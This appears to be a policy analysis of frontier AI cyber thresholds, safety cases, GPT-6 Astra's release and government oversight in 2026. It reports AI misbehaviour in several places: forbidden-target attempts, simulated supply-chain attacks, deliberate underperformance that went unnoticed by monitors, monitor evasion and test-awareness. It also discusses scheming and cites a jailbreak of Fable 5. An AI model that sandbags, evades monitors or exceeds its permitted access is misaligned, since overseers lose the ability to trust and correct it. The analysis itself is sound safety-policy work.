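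No developer appears to have adopted a risk-understanding threshold, under that or any other name, though OpenAI has some parts of one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model that could cause such harm, OpenAI staff must write a Safeguards Report covering how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and any notable limits of the evidence. A group of OpenAI's leaders then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI does not say how small the remaining risk must be or how strong the evidence must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post critical of the document, also found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

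### From a feared attack to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers work backwards from the attacks they fear, a process called *threat modelling*. Suppose a developer worries that a small criminal gang will use its model to shut down a hospital. The developer lists what the gang can already do and the steps of the attack, then identifies which steps the gang would struggle with without the model. A gang that can buy stolen passwords gains little from help with phishing. But if it cannot get from a receptionist's computer to the servers that hold patient records, a model that can do this unaided removes the main obstacle. The developer then looks for a test of that skill, such as a simulated hospital network, and decides what score should trigger extra protection.

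By early 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members had largely agreed on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. They had not agreed on how to recognise either. According to a Forum publication, several companies set their thresholds at "significant" or "meaningful" help without defining those words, and there is little consensus on what counts as a well-protected target.

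The frameworks also contain little about skilled, well-funded attackers such as state hackers, even though these attackers could do the most damage. The group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025 was probably one of them. Developers also have not settled how to count small gains to many novices, none of whom would be dangerous alone.

### What the frameworks require

The table lists four developers' cyber thresholds, as the Forum recorded them in January 2026, and what each developer committed to do when a model reached them.

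| Framework | Cyber threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Strong security for the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
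| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, from a general goal alone, it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for this level |
| Anthropic, before version 3 | The model can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits | Testing and expert advice, with tiered access as an option, but no fixed safeguards |
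| Google DeepMind, version 3 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Tighter security, and a reviewed safety case before general release |
| Meta, 2025 | The model can take over a well-protected company network, exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread losses through large-scale fraud | Meta withholds a model that significantly helps towards such an outcome, and stops development if the model would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |

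Google DeepMind's wording comes close to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. Meta describes outcomes, and its threshold for zero-days also depends on how quickly defenders respond. The same model could be above that threshold when maintainers are overwhelmed and below it once they have caught up.

Companies define labels such as "Critical" differently. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI's requires the model to do advanced work alone. The same model could therefore be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI.

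Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, a month after the Forum's comparison. Version 3 relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. It drops Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and allows the company to continue if it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Two months later, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders. This was the strictest major release of the year, but it is poor evidence that thresholds work because the decision seems to have been based more on the company's judgement than on any written cyber threshold.

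Google has also begun to vary access by user. According to Shao, its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes, it requires the developer to judge the users as well as the model. A single capability threshold is little help in judging users, because the model is equally capable whoever uses it.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest in the table, but in 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards would be good enough. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

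### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Without waiting to be sure, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it.

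Over the next 25 days OpenAI learned more about Astra's skill. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that test uses publicly known V8 flaws, so Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed more recently. OpenAI reports that Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and that it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. OpenAI's experts also watched it build the attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September the company designated Astra Critical.

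This evidence shows remarkable skill, but it does not settle whether Astra met OpenAI's definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described successful attacks on two, and Irregular saw none on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had always intended to use judgement as well as scores, and given the doubt, the stricter label was the cautious choice.

OpenAI also tested Astra's behavior by taking the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and placing tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that refused it permission for an action.

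Whether OpenAI kept to its rule about halting development is debatable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week training pause, after which smaller-scale work continued while the largest run remained on hold. At that stage OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, so the rule may not have applied in full. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, after setting new security and safety requirements for it and four days before designating Astra Critical.

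OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it does not appear to have done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and the version dated April 2025 still seems to be the latest. On 1 September OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in some detail and judged them sufficient, but it did not state in advance what result would have made them insufficient.

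The first customers got Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the original warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that they were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work.

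OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it never published an original release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. Some of the delay would probably have happened without any threshold, because the attack on Hugging Face had also forced OpenAI to rebuild its test environments that summer. The threshold had a clearer effect on the form of the release, which came with limits on security work and monitoring of customers' tasks. Such monitoring can take substantial computing power. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring in its research environment used about a fifth as much as the work being monitored.

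By November the restrictions had loosened only a little, with more defenders testing Astra through Daybreak Blue. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber on the same day that all of them got access to the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated High. OpenAI was therefore giving more customers access to its High-rated specialised model than to its Critical-rated one.

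But since September the general public had been using Astra itself, which is also rated Critical. So OpenAI can release a model rated Critical if it shows that its safeguards are good enough. The timing of release then depends on what evidence counts as sufficient.

### What clean test runs can establish

Astra's perfect record in the tests with forbidden targets is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the number of tests. If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how large *p* would have to be before such a clean record had only a 5% chance of happening. They need to solve

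(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows roughly how many runs testers need to support a given claim.

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
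| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The runs in the last row would be expensive for realistic security work. If each run matched the cost and length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take more than 50 years if done one after another. OpenAI could pay this and do many runs at once, but few outside testers could.

Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks may be too high. If customers gave a model a million tasks a week, it would fail about 100 times at that rate. Most of those failures might be harmless, but one might be as serious as the Hugging Face incident. A useful standard therefore needs to account for how serious the failures are and how heavily people will use the model.

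Another difficulty is that attackers can keep trying. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in material it was reading, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and filters or account bans might stop the attacker early. In its tests of persistent attackers, OpenAI sensibly counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the series.

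All these figures depend on the test runs resembling real use, and Astra's results show that this assumption can fail badly. Astra never went after the forbidden targets in OpenAI's tests, but it completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation. No number of clean runs in OpenAI's tests would have predicted those attacks. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

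Repeating a scenario provides less evidence than testing a new one. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each without a failure, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 30. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%, rather than 0.1%. In practice, models vary somewhat between runs, so the true limit would fall between those figures.

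A clean record can also mean that the model was too weak to do harm, or that the testers did not bring out its full skill (*elicitation*). This could be true of GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's simulation, since the model might do harm with better tools or more computing time. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by testing versions that hardly ever refuse, with the best available tools, and still treats every measurement of skill as a lower bound. Testers can prove that a model can write exploits with one working example, but if they fail a hundred times, someone else might still succeed. That is why "cannot rule out" was a reasonable trigger for caution in August.

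The inference is weakest if the model can tell that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of its tests and behaves well in those, only 600 of 3,000 clean runs provide any evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Nobody knows what percentage it actually recognises. OpenAI looks for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's. OpenAI also found that when testers told Astra to do badly in a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

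### Safety cases

Test results alone cannot show that a system is safe, so engineers in other dangerous industries combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which an explosion on an oil platform killed 167 people.

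Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a disaster, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. They add a fourth argument for future use, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause a disaster, at least through cyberattacks. It has to rely on controls such as filters and monitors, and on evidence that the model stays within its limits.

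OpenAI now uses safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Chinese news report on the document, OpenAI expects the safety-case process to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts slower releases in return for greater confidence. This process is the closest any developer has come to a risk-understanding threshold, but to become one it would need a published standard that a safety case could fail to meet.

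Tests of a model's behaviour are unlikely to meet any high standard of evidence that it is not *scheming*, meaning deliberately hiding aims its developers would reject. A scheming model could behave perfectly in tests and misbehave only rarely in use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that such tests cannot provide strong evidence against scheming, and criticises OpenAI for implying that they could.

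Controls are easier to test. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers could train a malicious agent, or act as one themselves, and count how often the monitors catch it. A safety case could then rely on the monitors without proof that the model is honest, but only if the monitors work, and Astra can sometimes evade them.

Safety cases can also become paperwork that doesn't test whether a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a launch date faces the same temptation to assume its model is safe, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company try to refute its safety case.

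### What an understanding threshold could require

A workable threshold would require results that a developer can produce. Suppose OpenAI wanted to open Astra's advanced security functions to everyone in Daybreak Blue.

A developer could begin by writing down a prediction, such as how many serious out-of-scope actions its monitors will flag in the next 10,000 tasks, and later publish it beside the result. A developer whose predictions are repeatedly wrong does not understand its model well enough to widen access, even if nothing terrible has happened. Experts can be badly wrong, as AISI was about Zero Energy. OpenAI already simulates its staff's coding tasks to forecast how often a model will misbehave, so it would mainly need to publish the comparison.

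Claims about the past are weaker evidence than predictions. Based on tests it ran after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public models in July would have prevented it. That may well be right, but the testers already knew what the attack looked like. A good explanation of an incident should also predict what a model will do in a new situation. Testing an explanation of the Hugging Face attack would mean varying the supposed causes (such as impossible tasks, a shared message board and missing safeguards) one at a time and checking whether the break-ins increase or stop as expected.

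Outsiders should test the safeguards as well as the model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI invites outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available, so they have no guaranteed role. The system card for Astra did include alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. A stricter rule would let outsiders choose some scenarios and keep them secret until the test, so the developer could not train the model to pass them. It would also give outsiders enough time and money to do a useful number of runs.

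Finally, the developer must decide beforehand what would make it withdraw access. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, but that would allow customers to keep their access during a review lasting weeks. A firmer commitment might be to narrow access automatically if serious out-of-scope actions occur at more than twice the forecast rate, or if a Blue user's exploit appears in a real attack.

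The developer also needs the means to act quickly. In November OpenAI described a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. Developers would need a similar way to stop customers' agents. Nobody can guarantee this for a model with open weights, so a developer should need much stronger evidence before publishing them.

The requirements can vary with the kind of access. A developer could accept weaker evidence for releasing a scanner that returns only flaws and suggested fixes, such as Claude Security, than for releasing a model that users can ask for exploits.

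### Whether the evidence would ever be enough

One objection is that nobody ever understands a model completely, so a cautious or self-interested company could always ask for one more study. The delay would harm defenders, and the calculation of whether to deploy or wait already includes that harm.

A fixed list of tests solves most of this problem. Developers can know when they have finished 3,000 runs in varied settings and whether the model failed in any of them, even if they can't know when they will "understand the risks". They can also set a deadline well inside the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up. If the evidence is incomplete on that date, the developer should say what is missing and offer only the forms of access that the evidence supports. OpenAI's September pause suggests that 11 days can be enough for a useful search.

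One drawback of a deadline is that people may stop looking for problems as it approaches. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the developer should miss the date, because the deadline is meant to prevent delays caused by a lack of curiosity or staff.

### Thresholds under competition

Companies may also lower a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped a prominent safety promise from the third version of its policy once it thought its rivals would not match it. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework just as its models approached the top level. It had good reasons, since the old text did not specify the Critical safeguards, but a company will find it hard to be impartial when it rewrites a rule that a product's release depends on.

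OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are. This is better than weakening safeguards quietly, and if every company followed the same rule, no two could keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer's safeguards would still set the minimum for everyone else.

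That minimum could soon be very low if open models match Astra in cyber skill during 2027, as Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects. OpenAI could then argue that its filters no longer prevent much misuse, and it might be right. The same argument would not justify weaker protection against a model's own misbehaviour, which does the same harm whatever other models exist. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from weakening that protection, but its framework does not treat the two kinds of safeguard separately at this point. A revised version could do so.

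## Whether developers or governments should decide the timing

OpenAI and Anthropic set the rules for their own releases and can change them when a rival makes progress. A government can bind every developer in its territory, but its officials may know less about the models and may have their own interests. In 2026 the United States tried both a voluntary review of new models and an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline. The European Union has legal powers over such models, while the United Kingdom tests them only if their developers agree.

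### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The government had already begun to influence who got the model. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power for both its existing users and the government.

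The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skill. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as *covered frontier models*. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help choose.

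The 30 days therefore come before the first selected defenders get the model, although news reports often describe them as the last 30 days before public release. In a programme like Project Glasswing, even Apple and Microsoft would have to wait. If the review delays a release and open-weight developers keep to their own schedules, 30 days would use up 14% to 25% of a head start of four to seven months. The 90 days in an earlier draft would have used up 43% to 75%.

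The review need not cause delay, however. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the shorter period lets companies complete the review alongside their other preparations. Sacks also said the framework should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not minor new versions. That distinction could miss important improvements, such as an update to Mythos Preview that doubled its successes in one of AISI's simulated networks.

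The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches are most urgent. This is useful when several companies are scanning the same code and maintainers cannot keep up with the reports. But the grant money sought under the order is meant for people who develop AI to detect vulnerabilities, while people to repair them are in shorter supply. Another provision would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

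The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed it without authority from an existing or new law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order nevertheless creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

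### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they had finished it by 3 August. The next day, White House staff presented it to selected companies, but the White House decided not to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished on 13 October.

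Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials reportedly prefer to see a model when it is nearly ready for release, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to correct a serious fault.

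In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies were relying partly on memory because officials had not let them copy or photograph the text. One source said the government simply expected developers to know when they were building a new frontier model. The government does not appear to have publicly designated any model as covered, not even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing partners or the definition of a covered model. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

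The framework also leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies in August that the framework might be extended to open models. But a voluntary American review would not change the release date of a Chinese model. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

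### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after signing the order, the Trump administration took a much stronger measure. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, the public model it had released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected defenders. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

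Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that attackers could use it. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and that defenders routinely did such work. More than 100 security leaders supported that view in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

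The dispute is about how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. If Anthropic was right, a criminal could have used another model, and the shutdown prevented little harm while depriving defenders of a useful tool. If the government had evidence that Fable 5 was much more dangerous than its rivals, even a few more days of access might have mattered. Officials disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could not tell which was true.

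The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers. Cutting off foreigners everywhere from a general-purpose service was unprecedented, and the Atlantic Council notes that the department did not tie its order to any particular prohibited use.

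Anthropic complied and negotiated, and by 27 June it had permission to restore some access to Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The Atlantic Council reports that, in return, the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also had to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

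The episode shows that a government can stop a closed model within hours of deciding to act. But the order came three days after Fable 5's release, too late to recover anything attackers had already obtained from the model. Export law also divides users by nationality, which is a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. An order to fix the safeguards by a set date, or to suspend only unverified accounts, might have reduced the danger while letting hospitals and security companies keep working.

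Testing before release might have found the weakness earlier. Commerce already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before deployment, but it is unclear whether its testers examined Fable 5 or what they found.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model, and that Congress write them into law with a notice period and a right of appeal. Officials would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified extending it. The 30-day limit would have made no difference to Fable 5, which returned after 19 days, but a written finding would have given Anthropic something specific to answer.

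### Requests that are hard to refuse

Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a repeatable process for future releases, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (The National, 2026). The table lists the government's known interventions that summer.

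| Model | What the government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Offline for everyone for 19 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Issued the same order | Partial return in late June, for approved US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to begin with selected partners | Public launch 13 days after the limited preview |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | No reported delay |

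A delay of 13 days is short compared with the time open-weight models take to catch up. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was weak evidence that the system was voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the shutdown an implicit threat to every later model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing, and adds that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company has to do to get approval.

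The government may also have gained control over which defenders get access first. In July it launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. By October Anthropic was openly reviewing applicants for its highest access tier with the US government, but its published rules mentioned no such review for the lower tiers.

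### European and British powers

European officials have clearer powers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the code of practice that helps them comply lists cyber offence as one of four such risks. Developers who sign the code must assess these risks and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. They must also report to the European Commission's AI Office when they release a model, but they do not need the Commission's approval first.

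The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, whereas the American framework reportedly has no process for public incident reports.

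Like the Commerce Department in June, the Commission can act after a release. The difference is that the law publicly sets out the Commission's powers, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether it can use them quickly enough if a model is dangerous.

European regulators can block a model from their market but cannot make an American company offer it there. European defenders could therefore face delays from both European regulators and the American government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the American framework. Some European institutions reportedly joined Project Glasswing in June, but the terms for restoring access to Mythos 5 a few weeks later favoured US organisations.

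Britain has a strong testing body, AISI, but no power to block a release. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. In pre-release tests, it found that Astra sometimes completed supply-chain attacks in a simulation, but only OpenAI could decide how to respond. The tests also suggest that American developers still shared models with at least one foreign government after the framework was finished.

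This arrangement depends on the goodwill of the developer and the US government. A developer could stop cooperating if AISI's findings threatened a launch, and the US government could object to sharing an unreleased model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security. A foreign defender can reduce this dependence by keeping an open-weight model ready, which no government can switch off, though it will be less capable than the best closed models.

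### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. The signatories promised to monitor models during training and deployment, prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and have internal teams and outsiders check the controls, an arrangement Trump called "self-policing".

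On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

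These commitments could improve containment, which failed repeatedly in the summer, but none of the published dates concerns when a company may release a model. The companies also hire their own auditors. Public companies do too, but financial auditors can face legal penalties for approving false figures. The accord is voluntary, so an AI auditor would have much less protection against a client who disliked the findings.

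Federal agencies separately published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says they include stopping unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Following the containment advice in early July would have required OpenAI to deal with the agents' message board before restarting its cyber tests.

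### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Developers know their models better than anyone else, and can change filters or close accounts without waiting for an agency. But they have not always used that knowledge well. OpenAI staff saw signs in May of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack in July. A company also loses money when it delays a model, while much of the harm from releasing it too soon falls on other people.

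Governments have information that developers lack, such as intelligence about which foreign groups are trying to attack power grids. But they also have conflicts of interest. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it could get a powerful tool for finding zero-days up to 30 days before any outside defender. The order leaves restrictions on the government's use of the model to the framework. Without seeing the framework, software makers cannot know whether the agency must report the flaws it finds or may keep some for spying.

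The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch a mistake, because the NSA both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards, and that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, which would preserve most of the secrecy the benchmark needs.

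Government expertise can also depend on the companies, because agencies need access to frontier models to keep up. Defense One (2026) relayed a report in June that the NSA's red teams, which attack systems to test their defences, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, the developer's partner programme.

### Speed and competition

Binding approval can assure each company that its rivals will also wait, if the law requires the same tests of all of them. No developer can give that assurance alone. Voluntary review helps only if each company believes that its rivals will take part and abide by the results.

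Sacks warns that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", since an American law could not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights abroad. He is right that a long national delay would let foreign models catch up. But a 30-day review would preserve most of the usual lead of four to seven months. His objection is also weak against delays that stop a company's own agents from breaking into other people's systems.

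Government approval could also reduce domestic competition. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will entrench government-approved closed models. High-security storage, detailed logs and a month of review would cost a large company little compared with training a frontier model, but could burden a small one. Limiting review to models above a high threshold of cyber capability would spare most small developers, provided they could find out what the threshold was.

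### Political misuse and the right to appeal

An official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars can demand concessions unrelated to security. The James Madison Institute fears that a government could use this power to restrict what models may say. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other.

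Anthropic's experience illustrates these concerns. Months before the export controls, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued to overturn it. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, since Fable 5's safeguards may have had a serious weakness, but the government's secrecy made it impossible to rule out hostility. A published test would protect companies from unfair treatment and officials from unfair suspicion.

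John Coleman of the civil liberties group FIRE objects on constitutional grounds. He told The National that people who develop and use AI have free-speech rights under the First Amendment, and that nobody knew what factors the government used when it restricted access. Even if a court accepted licensing in principle, it would probably want clear criteria and a prompt way to challenge a refusal.

The June order explicitly gives companies no right to sue under it, and the framework is secret. A defender whom Anthropic rejects has no outside appeal either, but can read the company's criteria and apply to a competitor. A company that the government has ordered to switch off a model has no other authority to apply to.

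A law could let officials stop a dangerous release while limiting how they use that power. The Center for American Progress recommends a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly reversal by Congress. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI evaluate models and let Commerce's export-control bureau act only on CAISI's written findings. Because companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can be used against them, the Atlantic Council says the threshold for review should not depend on what they volunteer.

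The American testing centre is not ready for this role. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber took only days, but would have cost the centre 12% of its annual budget.
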